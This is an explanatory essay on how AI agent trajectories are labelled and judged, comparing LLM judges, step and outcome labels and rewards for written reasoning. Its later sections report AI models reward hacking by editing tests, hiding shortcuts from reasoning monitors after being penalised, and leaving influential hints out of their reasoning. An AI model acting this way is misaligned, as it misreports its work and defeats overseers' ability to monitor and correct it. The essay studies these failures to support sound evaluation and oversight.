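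How a model was asked to evaluate a run mattered as much as which model was used. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) evaluates each step of a run separately. On TRAIL, this located errors up to 3.5 times as accurately as the strongest earlier method. The same model did several times better this way than when it had to list every error in the whole run at once. The 3.5 figure is the best case, and a multiple of a low score can still be low, but the direction fits what other teams have found.

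Models do best when they check one written criterion at a time. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, collected 2,458 yes-or-no questions about agents' work. Of these, 843 concern coding trajectories averaging 49,400 tokens (the word fragments a model reads), and the rest concern finished research reports. Professional annotators and a separate internal group labelled every item independently, agreed on 90.4% of them (kappa 0.81), and then resolved their disagreements. The work took about 500 person-hours, or 12 minutes per final label, which would cost $4 per label at $20 an hour.

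The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria the agent met and its accuracy on criteria the agent failed. Guessing scores 50. The human row compares the annotators' original labels with the final ones.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding trajectories | Tool-use criteria in coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 94.5 | 90.5 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 | 89.7 |
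| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 86.5 | 90.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 | 81.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9 | 77.1 | 73.6 |

For checking clear criteria on coding runs, a good model is already about as accurate as a trained annotator. GPT-5.4 came within about one point of the human annotators on trajectories. The comparison slightly favours the annotators because the final labels came from their own work. If both groups of annotators made the same mistake, it became the final label, and a model that answered correctly was marked wrong. The models tested date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

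However, the questions had to be clear. Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the original criteria, including those that depended on personal preference or on information outside the record. They did not test whether a model can choose the better of two runs, notice an omission that no criterion mentions, or decide whether a medical test was necessary.

Their example of a typical mistake involves an agent with a hidden instruction never to reveal secrets such as passwords, or the instruction itself. When a user asks for a payment key, the agent refuses but explains that the workspace has a rule against exposing secrets. The criterion is whether the agent avoided disclosing its instructions. The judge wrongly answers yes because the agent protected the key, even though it had disclosed the rule. In other cases, judges were too strict and added requirements that the criterion didn't contain.

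Small errors also add up over a long rubric. If a judge is right on 89.4% of criteria and its errors are independent, it will mark all 20 criteria for a run correctly only 11% of the time. A human annotator who is right on 90.5% would do so 14% of the time. An average over many criteria is still usable with these error rates, but a rule that fails a run for missing any checkpoint is not, whether a model or a person does the marking.

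Longer records seem to be harder for models. Every judge in the table scored lower on coding trajectories than on research reports, which average only 7,100 tokens. People also scored lower on the trajectories, and the two sets ask about different things, so length isn't the only possible reason. But length matters when a judge answers several questions at once. When Peng and colleagues put four or five criteria in a single request, all six models they tested lost accuracy on coding trajectories, often by more than ten points, while accuracy on the shorter reports changed little.

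A model that answers one question at a time has to process the trajectory again for each one. Twenty criteria on a 49,400-token run take about a million tokens, and five votes on each criterion take five million. Repeated votes helped mainly up to three to five, because they cancel random errors but not mistakes that the model makes consistently. Using the model this way is still likely to be cheaper than the four person-hours needed for 20 labels at 12 minutes each, but it costs far more than a quick draft in Annotrace, which costs a fraction of a cent.

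Models do much worse at describing what an agent is doing. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-OSS-120B to sort the agent's behaviour at each step into categories such as planning, reasoning and reflection. On 56 steps that a person also labelled, the overall kappa between the model and the person was only 0.30. It was 0.22 for planning and slightly below zero for reflection. The person found 13 steps that involved memory, and the model found none.

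Their use of a model is still understandable, because a person would need about 19,000 hours to label all 947,383 steps in the dataset at the 1.2 minutes per step that coding runs took in TRAIL. The low kappa also may not be due entirely to the model. Zhao and colleagues had only one human annotator, so they couldn't measure how far two people would agree, and Qi and colleagues' annotators reached only about 0.4 when they sorted errors into categories. If people can't apply a set of categories consistently, using a model instead makes the labels cheaper but no more meaningful.

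Models still do worse than people on judgements between these extremes. They matched only about 70% of Fan and colleagues' final step labels. In *LongRCA Bench*, two annotators agreed with each other on the root cause almost twice as often as the best automated method agreed with an annotator.

There is too little evidence to justify replacing experts for clinical and legal trajectories. Even on clinical workflow, where MedCTA's LLM judge ranked the agents in the same order as the clinician, its scores were less than half the clinician's. That might not matter to a developer who needs only a ranking, but using the judge's scores to decide which runs are good enough to train on would select a very different set than using the clinician's.

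A developer can still use models to choose which trajectories an expert should review. Peng and colleagues found that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 made mostly different mistakes on coding trajectories, with an average overlap of only 20.6% between their sets of errors. GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict and the other two too lenient. Disagreement between the models is therefore a good reason to have an expert check a trajectory. The expert would also need to read some of the cases on which all three agree, because a fifth of the errors is still a lot, and all three will miss a problem if they lack the information needed to spot it, such as Anna's deadline.

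## Do trajectory labels produce better agents?

In most experiments so far, step labels on agent trajectories improved results by a few percentage points over checking outcomes alone. Language models, not people, wrote nearly all of those labels.

A label can influence an agent in several ways. The table shows how each would work in the antibiotic case, where the agent finds the real kidney value in run A and invents one in run B.

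| Route | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Process reward model | Trains a model that scores inventing a value low and looking it up high, then uses the scores as rewards while the agent practises |
| Direct preference optimisation | Adjusts the agent itself so that run A becomes more likely and run B less likely |
| Filtering imitation data | Trains the agent to copy run A, and drops run B or only its bad steps |
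| Choosing among attempts | Lets the agent try several times and delivers the attempt with the best scores, without changing the agent |
| Calibrating an LLM judge | Trains or prompts a judge until its labels match people's, then uses it in any of the other routes |

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) keeps the preference formula that Christiano and colleagues used, but replaces the total reward of a run with

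β × log(π(run) / π₀(run))

Here π(run) is the probability that the agent in training would take the actions in that run, π₀(run) is the same probability before training, and β sets how strongly training keeps the agent close to its old behaviour. Step 1 still cancels out, but step 3 doesn't, even though its wording is the same in both runs, because the recommendation follows a real value in one run and an invented one in the other. DPO therefore adjusts the probabilities of steps 2 and 3 together. SWEET-RL separates them by first training a critic on pairs of runs. As Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, the critic's score for a run has to be the sum of its scores for the steps, and the step scores then guide DPO.

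### Choosing the best of several attempts

The largest gain from step labels comes from ToolComp. Nath and colleagues had a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, make 50 attempts at each question. They repeatedly drew 30 of the 50, used a reward model to pick one, and checked whether that attempt's answer was right. They had trained the reward models on runs labelled by GPT-4o.

| Who made the attempts | Outcome reward model | Process reward model |
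|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.9% | 42.7% |
| The same model after training on corrected runs | About 49% | 60.3% |

These are gains of 19 and 11 percentage points, but they depend on how the researchers combined the process reward model's step scores into one score per run. Using the highest step score gave the 60.3%. Using the lowest gave 23.7%, the average 25.7% and the product 23.1%, all about half the outcome reward model's result.

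The highest score usually belonged to a late step, and Nath and colleagues consider late steps a better sign of success. But using the highest score makes the process reward model behave more like a judge of how the run ended. Run B would lose nothing for its invented kidney value as long as some other step scored well. Using the lowest score would catch the invention, but it would also reject every agent that made a mistake and then fixed it. The experiment is good evidence that training on step labels helps find right answers, but much weaker evidence that it helps find sound work.

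Finer labels also did worse. With one label for the whole step, including the tool's result, accuracy was 60.3%, and without the result it was 55.4%. With separate labels for the thought, the action and the action input, it fell to 49.5% and 45.7%. Separate labels still help a person diagnose an error, but a developer who only wants to train a reward model may not need to pay for them. (Human labels could behave differently if they are less noisy than GPT-4o's.)

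Fan and colleagues tested whether step labels add anything once a judge has assessed the outcome. Each judge model read eight attempts at every question in a set from the GAIA research benchmark. In the outcome-only condition, the researchers took the first attempt that the judge predicted to be successful. In the two-stage condition, they used the judge's step labels to choose among the attempts that had passed the outcome check.

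| Judge | Outcome only | Outcome, then steps | Extra right answers, if there were 53 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 37.7% | 43.4% | 3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 35.9% | 50.9% | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2% | 49.1% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 56.6% | 64.2% | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.6% | 58.5% | 1 |

All five judges did better with step labels, though two improved by only one question. The outcome-only condition is also a weak baseline, because it breaks ties by taking the earliest tied attempt. Taking the most common answer among the eight attempts, with no judge, was right 49.1% of the time, and only three judges beat that even with step labels. Using step labels in place of outcome judgements, by choosing the attempt with the highest share of good steps, beat the outcome-only condition only for the two Qwen judges.

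### Learning from failed runs

Developers often train a small agent to copy the runs of a stronger one. They usually keep only the successful runs, which can waste a lot of data. In SWE-smith, a collection of about 25,000 coding runs, 61% failed.

Slinko and colleagues at JetBrains kept the failed runs but didn't train the student model to produce the harmful steps in them. Claude Sonnet 4 marked those steps for about 13 cents per run. The student still reads them as part of the history. If the agent in run B later admitted that it had invented the kidney value and looked up the real one, the student would learn to make that correction but not to invent the value.

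In an example from JetBrains Research's *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, on the company's blog, an agent starts to fix a bug before reproducing it, which its instructions forbid. Training would skip that step but keep a later one in which the agent repairs a faulty line in its own test script.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on several mixtures and tested each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, seven times over.

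| Training data (5,000 runs of each kind) | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0% |
| Failed runs | 27.7% |
| Successful and failed runs | 28.5% |
| Successful and failed runs, harmful steps skipped in both | 29.4% |
| Failed runs, harmful steps skipped | 29.7% |
| Successful runs | 30.9% |
| Successful runs, plus failed runs with harmful steps skipped | 32.2% |

The method beat the usual practice by 1.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3), or six to seven issues out of 500. That gain is small, given that two models trained on the same data with different random seeds differed by 1.1 points on average. A more convincing comparison used only failed runs and repeated the training. Three models trained on every step averaged 28.5%, and two trained without the harmful steps averaged 29.7%.

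The winning mixture also contained twice as many runs as the set of successful runs it beat. SWE-smith has nearly 10,000 successful runs, so the researchers could have compared the mixture with about 10,000 successes, but they didn't report that test.

The step labels were poor. When the researchers labelled 444 steps by hand, Claude matched only 58.6% of their labels. It found 28% of the harmful steps, and 40% of the steps it called harmful weren't. Better labels might therefore produce a larger gain, but the 29.4% result in the table is a reason for caution. In that test, the researchers also skipped the steps that Claude had marked as harmful in successful runs, only about 4% of the total, and the result fell by 2.8 points. Either Claude had marked some of the most useful steps, or chance differences between training runs are larger than the gain the method is supposed to produce.

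Some steps can be labeled without a judge. In *SWE-Lego* (2026), a program searches the terminal output for error messages and excludes from training the actions that caused them, except when the agent was running tests or reproducing a bug. This improved the trained model by over 2 points. The method easily removes invalid commands, but it misses mistakes that produce no error message, such as an invented kidney value.

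A developer can also filter whole runs by the quality of the process. In *AgentDiagnose*, Ou, Guo and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro score 46,000 web-browsing examples on qualities such as planning, reading pages correctly and backtracking from mistakes. A small model trained on the best 6,000 completed 8.7% of tasks in the WebArena benchmark, compared with 7.8% for one trained on all of them. Using less data is helpful, but the researchers didn't test a model trained on 6,000 examples chosen at random. When they checked the scores against student volunteers' ratings of 30 trajectories, the average correlation was 0.57, but it was only 0.39 for backtracking and exploration, the quality closest to error recovery.

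### Rewarding a legal agent for its searches

In *LegalEvolver*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a legal agent with rewards for its intermediate steps. The agent reads the facts of a Chinese criminal case, searches statutes, precedents and sentencing guidelines, and predicts the applicable law, the charge and the prison term.

In one example, a defendant borrows someone's phone and runs off with it. A search for the elements of fraud is too vague, because the case depends on whether the owner meant to give up the phone permanently, which separates fraud from theft. A better search includes the borrowed phone, the defendant's escape with it and the choice between fraud and theft.

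The researchers compared runs that made better and worse predictions on the same case. A language model proposed criteria that might explain the difference, such as including the decisive facts in the search. The researchers kept the criteria that also separated better runs from worse ones in new pairs. During reinforcement learning, another model scored every search against the criteria, and the agent's reward combined its average score with the accuracy of its prediction. The researchers then rebuilt the criteria from the improved agent's runs and repeated the process.

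| Version of the agent (all based on Qwen3-8B) | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Search tools, no training | 45.2 |
| Trained to copy successful runs | 58.5 |
| Reinforcement learning on outcomes alone | 59.9 |
| Training with general principles for good searches | 60.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on outcomes and legal search criteria | 61.5 |

Rewarding the searches as well as the outcome scored 1.6 points higher than rewarding the outcome alone. Legal criteria scored 1.1 points higher than general ones, but this is only a rough estimate of the benefit of domain-specific criteria because the two methods also differ in other ways.

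Legal experts had only an indirect role, and no lawyer labelled a run. The researchers studied how experts search and used the findings to write rules for improving the agent's queries. The courts' recorded judgments determined which runs were better, and language models wrote and applied the criteria. None of the experiments described here compares an agent trained on domain experts' trajectory labels with an otherwise identical agent trained on generalists' labels, so they can't show whether a doctor's or lawyer's labels are worth the higher price.

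### Training a judge on human labels

One of these experiments used people's own step labels to train a judge rather than an agent. Fan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a model for matching the labels that computer science graduates had given to 800 trajectories. The model's accuracy on the other 200 labelled trajectories rose from 55.3% to 74.6%.

The improvement is real but smaller than it looks. About 63% of the dataset's labels are +1, so the untrained model did worse than it would have by marking every step +1. Each task also appears in five trajectories. Unless the researchers kept all five on the same side of the train-test split, the judge's training data included other runs of the test tasks. The researchers didn't use the trained judge to improve an agent, which is the experiment that would test whether human labels lead to better behaviour.

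### The case for outcome labels

In both the coding and the legal experiments, most of the improvement came without step labels. The legal agent gained 16.3 points in total, and 14.7 with outcome labels alone. In the coding experiment, even training on failed runs improved the student a great deal, because a stronger model had produced them. Replacing failed runs with successful ones, which takes only an outcome label, added 3.2 points. Including failed runs with step labels then added another 1.3.

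Developers have also trained strong reasoning models without step labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes DeepSeek-R1's training as using only outcome rewards. It infers from OpenAI's published research that OpenAI's reasoning models used process rewards as well, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed its training method.

The early evidence for process rewards came from studies of mathematics by Uesato and colleagues (2022) and Lightman and colleagues (2023). *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the gain in the second study at about 8% over outcome labels. Researchers have since tried to avoid the expense of human step labels. Shen and colleagues restarted a model from each step, but this takes a lot of computation. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that automatic step labels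 can still be worse than labels from people or LLM judges.

The gap may be closing. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write out its reasoning about a solution, label each step and then predict whether the final answer was right. Only the final answers were labelled in the training data. With 3,200 labelled examples, the model scored 85.2 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in a mathematical solution, and beat GPT-5.4-Instruct and Claude Opus 4.7, which were given only a prompt. If this carries over fully to agents, developers could get step labels from outcomes alone, at least in tasks where a program can check those outcomes.

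*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) points out that outcome labels can reward flawed runs that happen to reach the right answer. More data doesn't fix this. If most patients have normal kidneys, the agent in run B will be rewarded for inventing the value far more often than penalized.

They are also uninformative when every attempt at a task fails, because all the attempts get the same label. For coding, *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) has a rubric that gives credit to a failed run if it moved closer to the bug, gathered useful evidence and did no extra damage.

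### How much information does an outcome contain?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that outcome labels can be nearly as informative as step labels. Their learner receives many runs, each with only a total score, and fits step rewards that add up to those totals. The fitted rewards may be wrong for individual steps, as long as they predict the totals of the runs that the newly trained agent will produce.

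The obstacle is that the new agent won't behave like the one that produced the data. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two choices at each. That gives about a million possible runs (2²⁰), too many to collect, but only 40 combinations of step and choice. An agent that chooses at random makes each choice half the time. Jia and colleagues showed that the data only have to cover the 40 combinations. The same holds for preferences between whole runs, including when developers use them for DPO.

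They also proved a result about how to turn outcomes into rewards for individual steps. If a developer can estimate the chance of success before and after a step, the reward should be the change in that chance, not the chance itself. Otherwise, an agent with a 90% chance of success could earn a reward of 0.9 for every needless step.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, worked out the price of having only outcome labels. Let H be the number of steps and ε the shortfall from the best agent that the developer will accept. In the worst case, the number of runs needed grows as

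- H³/ε² with a label on every step
- H⁴/ε² with one label per run

Outcome labels therefore need about H times as many runs, or 50 times as many for a 50-step task, ignoring constants. Preferences between runs follow the same pattern.

These results are less reassuring for language-model agents because the count of 40 combinations assumes that different runs pass through the same situations. A language-model agent's situation includes everything it has read and written so far, so two runs that differ at step 2 are still in different situations at step 20. Covering every situation therefore requires covering every run. A reward model that treats similar situations alike can avoid this requirement, but how well it does so has to be tested.

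The proofs also assume that a run's value is the sum of its steps' values. Ren and Xie analyze a case where this assumption fails because a run succeeds only if every step is right. In the 20-step task, a random agent would succeed about once in a million runs, so almost every label would be "failed". Their bound implies that any method using only these labels could need more than 260,000 runs to do reasonably well, whereas step labels would reveal the right choices almost immediately. This is a worst case, and a coding agent that already resolves 30% of issues has plenty of successes to learn from. The result is more relevant to long clinical tasks in which one missed check fails the whole case.

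*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that gather their own data while they learn. It constructs tasks of only two steps in which outcome labels require exponentially more data than step labels as the reward function becomes more complex. It also shows that an agent that first fits a reward model and then explores using its scores can get stuck in behaviour that never exposes the reward model's mistakes.

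Whether a developer should collect outcome labels or step labels depends largely on who or what judges the outcome. By Ren and Xie's calculation, 50 runs with one label each are worth roughly one 50-step run with a label on every step. If a program can check the result, the 50 outcome labels cost almost nothing and are the better choice. But a doctor who has to read the whole run to judge it has already done most of the work, so it makes sense to have the doctor label the steps too.

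## What happens when ratings of written reasoning are used as a reward?

A doctor who labels the steps of a clinical agent's run may also rate its written reasoning. A developer can use those ratings to measure the agent or to reward it during training. Rewarding the reasoning makes the agent write more of what raters approve of, either because it acts for better reasons or because it writes better-sounding reasons for the same actions. In the second case, the ratings go up while the behaviour stays the same, so they are no longer a useful measure of the agent.

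### Does written reasoning reflect what drives a model's choices?

Researchers often test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by asking the model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint added, such as a remark that an expert favours answer A. If the model switches to A, the hint evidently affected its choice, and faithful reasoning would mention it.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions. Depending on the model, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of the cases where it had changed the answer. Young also cites a 2025 study with lower figures, 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. These rates are rough because automated classifiers decided what counted as an acknowledgement. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the results differed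 by up to 12.9 percentage points. The tests also used exam questions, not agent trajectories with tools.

Annotators may not see the full reasoning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (OpenAI, 2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues suggest that developers show users a summary written by another model, so that they don't have to train the raw reasoning to be presentable. Outside annotators might get the same summary.

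*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gives some idea of what a reader loses without the raw reasoning. It covers 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced the answer. In 55.4% of them, the model mentioned the hint in its private reasoning but not in the visible answer, and in 11.8% it mentioned the hint in neither. Someone who read only the answer would therefore miss the hint in 67.2% of cases, compared with 11.8% for someone who read both texts. With a summary in place of the raw reasoning, the rate would probably be somewhere in between, depending on how often the summary kept the mention of the hint.

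There is a good argument that written reasoning is more informative than the hint tests suggest. Shah and Farquhar (2026) report in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that their safety team at Google DeepMind agrees reasoning is often unfaithful, but mostly on easy tasks, where the model can reach the answer without writing anything down. On a hard task, the model needs the text to work things out, so the text should contain the relevant information. A long agent run contains both easy and hard decisions. Planning a sixty-step search probably requires written reasoning, but inventing a kidney value, as the agent does in trajectory B of the antibiotic case, doesn't.

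Most models are also bad at disguising their reasoning on request. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presents this as reassuring. The study behind it asked models to follow instructions about their reasoning, such as answering a genetics question without writing "chromosome". Most models followed such instructions less than 10% of the time in their reasoning, but 38% to 69% of the time in their final output, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. Google's Gemini models generally have more control than OpenAI's, as Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

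If a model can't change how it writes its reasoning on request, that is somewhat reassuring for a developer who only measures the reasoning, but less so for one who rewards it. Training can still change how the model writes by reinforcing whichever wording happened to score well.

### When a penalty reaches the reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives Google's account of a training run in which the company accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning for shortcuts. A shortcut, or "reward hack", earns the reward without doing the task properly, for example by editing a test instead of fixing the program. The run was small and not part of any production model. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

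| Measure | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who rated only the reasoning would have concluded that shortcuts had fallen by more than half, when they had probably become more common. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, from 100 to 126, then shortcuts the reasoning didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it discussed openly would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A reader would still have seen most of the shortcuts at the end, but would have missed four times as many as at the start.

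In a comparable run where the reasoning was not visible, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. The penalty may not have caused the increase in shortcuts, since ordinary reinforcement learning also encourages any shortcut that earns a reward.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes using a language model to read agents' reasoning and penalise "bad thoughts". The penalty didn't stop most of the misbehaviour, and the agents learned to hide their intent. Baker and colleagues found that a little of this training made agents more capable without making them cheat more, and that the hiding came with further training. They also warn that it is difficult to tell from the reasoning when agents have begun to hide their intent.

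The raters in OpenAI's experiment were language models, and I would not expect people to be immune.

Shah and Farquhar report that human raters checking facts did much better when an AI system supplied evidence, but that also showing them the system's reasoning and confidence could make them trust it too much and lower their accuracy. A reward model trained on such ratings would favour persuasive reasoning, even when it is unsound.

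### Agent-RRM and the case for rewarding reasoning

Rewarding reasoning can still produce better agents. Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents*, trained a reward model called Agent-RRM, which reads a whole trajectory and writes an analysis, a critique and a score from 0 to 1. It learned from judgements by GPT-OSS-120B, so no human annotator or domain expert rated the reasoning. A small agent based on Qwen3-8B then practised with this reward:

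reward = correctness of the final answer + 0.3 × Agent-RRM's score

In a second version, the agent also read the critique during training and tried again, and both attempts earned rewards. At test time, it received no critique.

| Benchmark (% correct) | Correctness only | With the score | With the score and critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle (questions that combine several facts) | 61.6 | 72.8 | 76.8 |
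| xbench (web research) | 32.0 | 41.0 | 43.0 |
| GAIA, text questions (research with tools) | 34.0 | 36.9 | 43.7 |
| WebWalkerQA (finding facts within websites) | 43.5 | 45.3 | 46.2 |
| MuSiQue (questions that combine several facts) | 28.1 | 28.3 | 31.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.5 | 94.1 | 95.1 |

Adding the score improved results on 11 of the 12 benchmarks, with a median gain of 2.5 points. The agents found the right answer more often, which is hard to explain if they had learned only to write more impressively.

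But the main experiments measure right answers and don't test for concealment, so an agent could have learned both to search better and to leave doubtful steps out of its reasoning. On the two benchmarks where the researchers varied the weight of the score, results levelled off between 0.2 and 0.4 and dipped slightly at 0.5. The researchers suggest that too much weight on intermediate steps distracts the agent from finishing the task. Learning to raise the reward model's score without reasoning better could produce the same dip.

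A low weight also gives less protection than it seems to. The training method compares several attempts at the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, and two attempts at the antibiotic task both recommend the right dose but get reasoning scores of 0.9 and 0.5:

| Weight on the score | Rewards | After subtracting the average and dividing |
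|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.27 and 1.15 | +1 and −1 |
| 0.03 | 1.027 and 1.015 | +1 and −1 |

When all the attempts at a task are right, or all are wrong, the reasoning score alone determines which ones training reinforces. Cutting the score's weight to a tenth has no effect in these cases, which will be common on tasks the agent has nearly mastered.

The content of the ratings probably matters more than their weight in the reward. An agent that earns a higher score by planning its searches more carefully will also find more answers, so both parts of the reward encourage the same behavior. A penalty for discussing shortcuts conflicts with the rest of the reward, because an agent can take the shortcut without mentioning it, avoid the penalty and still earn the rest. This would explain why Agent-RRM helped and Google's penalty backfired, although no experiment here compares the two kinds of rating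 directly. A criterion such as "the plan covers every part of the question" therefore looks like a safer reward than "the reasoning shows no intent to cheat".

### Rating reasoning without spoiling it

The most cautious choice is to use ratings of reasoning only for evaluation. Google has a similar rule for its automated monitors, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes its statement that it avoids training directly against them or using their outputs as a training signal. The developer gives up any improvement the ratings could have brought, which is a real loss when a doctor has spent 25 minutes on each run. Baker and colleagues call the general loss from leaving reasoning out of the reward a "monitorability tax".

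The rule is also easy to break by accident. Dropping a run from the imitation data because its reasoning looks poor trains the model on the rating. Direct preference optimisation on whole runs does the same if the annotators' preferences depended partly on the reasoning and the training adjusts the probability of the reasoning text.

Another option is to reward actions and tool use but not the text of the reasoning. If the developer penalises the false claim about kidney function in trajectory B, the agent can avoid the penalty by looking up the value, or by leaving out the claim and still recommending the same dose. A run that only leaves out the claim would be just as unsafe as trajectory B and harder for an annotator to catch.

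The developer can instead penalise the agent for recommending a dose that depends on kidney function when no tool had returned a kidney result. The agent can't avoid this penalty by rewording its reasoning. A clinician has to specify only once which drugs need a kidney result, and a program can then apply the rule to every run. The developer can also penalise the claim of normal kidney function in the final message, because the doctor relies on that message and an annotator can compare it with the tool results.

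An agent might still learn to look up the value and ignore it, so the training cases should include patients with poor kidney function, for whom the standard dose is wrong. Annotators who supply these rewards should also rate the run with the reasoning removed, since a convincing explanation could make them more lenient about the actions.

This approach can't catch faults that don't show in the actions. For example, the agent might recommend an antibiotic because the doctor called it a favourite, but cite only the guideline. Every lookup may still be correct. Leaving the reasoning out of the reward doesn't make it faithful, either. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues trained models in an environment that rewarded wrong answers when a hint pointed to them. After ordinary reinforcement learning, 88% of responses exploited a hint without admitting it. When the researchers first taught the model to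 acknowledge such hints, the figure was 6%. That first stage does train the text of the reasoning, but it trains the model to disclose hints rather than to make a good impression. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) also reports that standard reinforcement learning can leave shortcuts under-reported, and proposes restructuring training so that the information behind an answer has to pass through the written reasoning.

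A developer who rewards reasoning can keep some ratings out of training as a check. One group of clinicians could supply the rewards while another rates separate runs for evaluation. This takes more expert time and leaves fewer labels for training. The check may also fail, because training that makes reasoning more persuasive to the first group could make it more persuasive to the second as well.

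A stronger check compares the reasoning with the agent's behaviour instead of relying on a reader's opinion. The developer could give the clinical agent the same case with and without the doctor's remark about a favourite antibiotic, and count how often the remark changes the recommendation but the reasoning doesn't mention it. If this becomes more common during training, the reasoning is becoming less informative, even if the clinicians' ratings are improving. The developer shouldn't add the test to the reward or keep adjusting the training until the agent passes, because either would make the test a target and therefore a less reliable check.

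Researchers are also trying to check reasoning against the model's internal computation. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) translates the activity in a model's layers into words as the model writes each part of its reasoning, then trains a classifier to detect where the reasoning becomes unfaithful. A clinician reading a trajectory has no access to that evidence.
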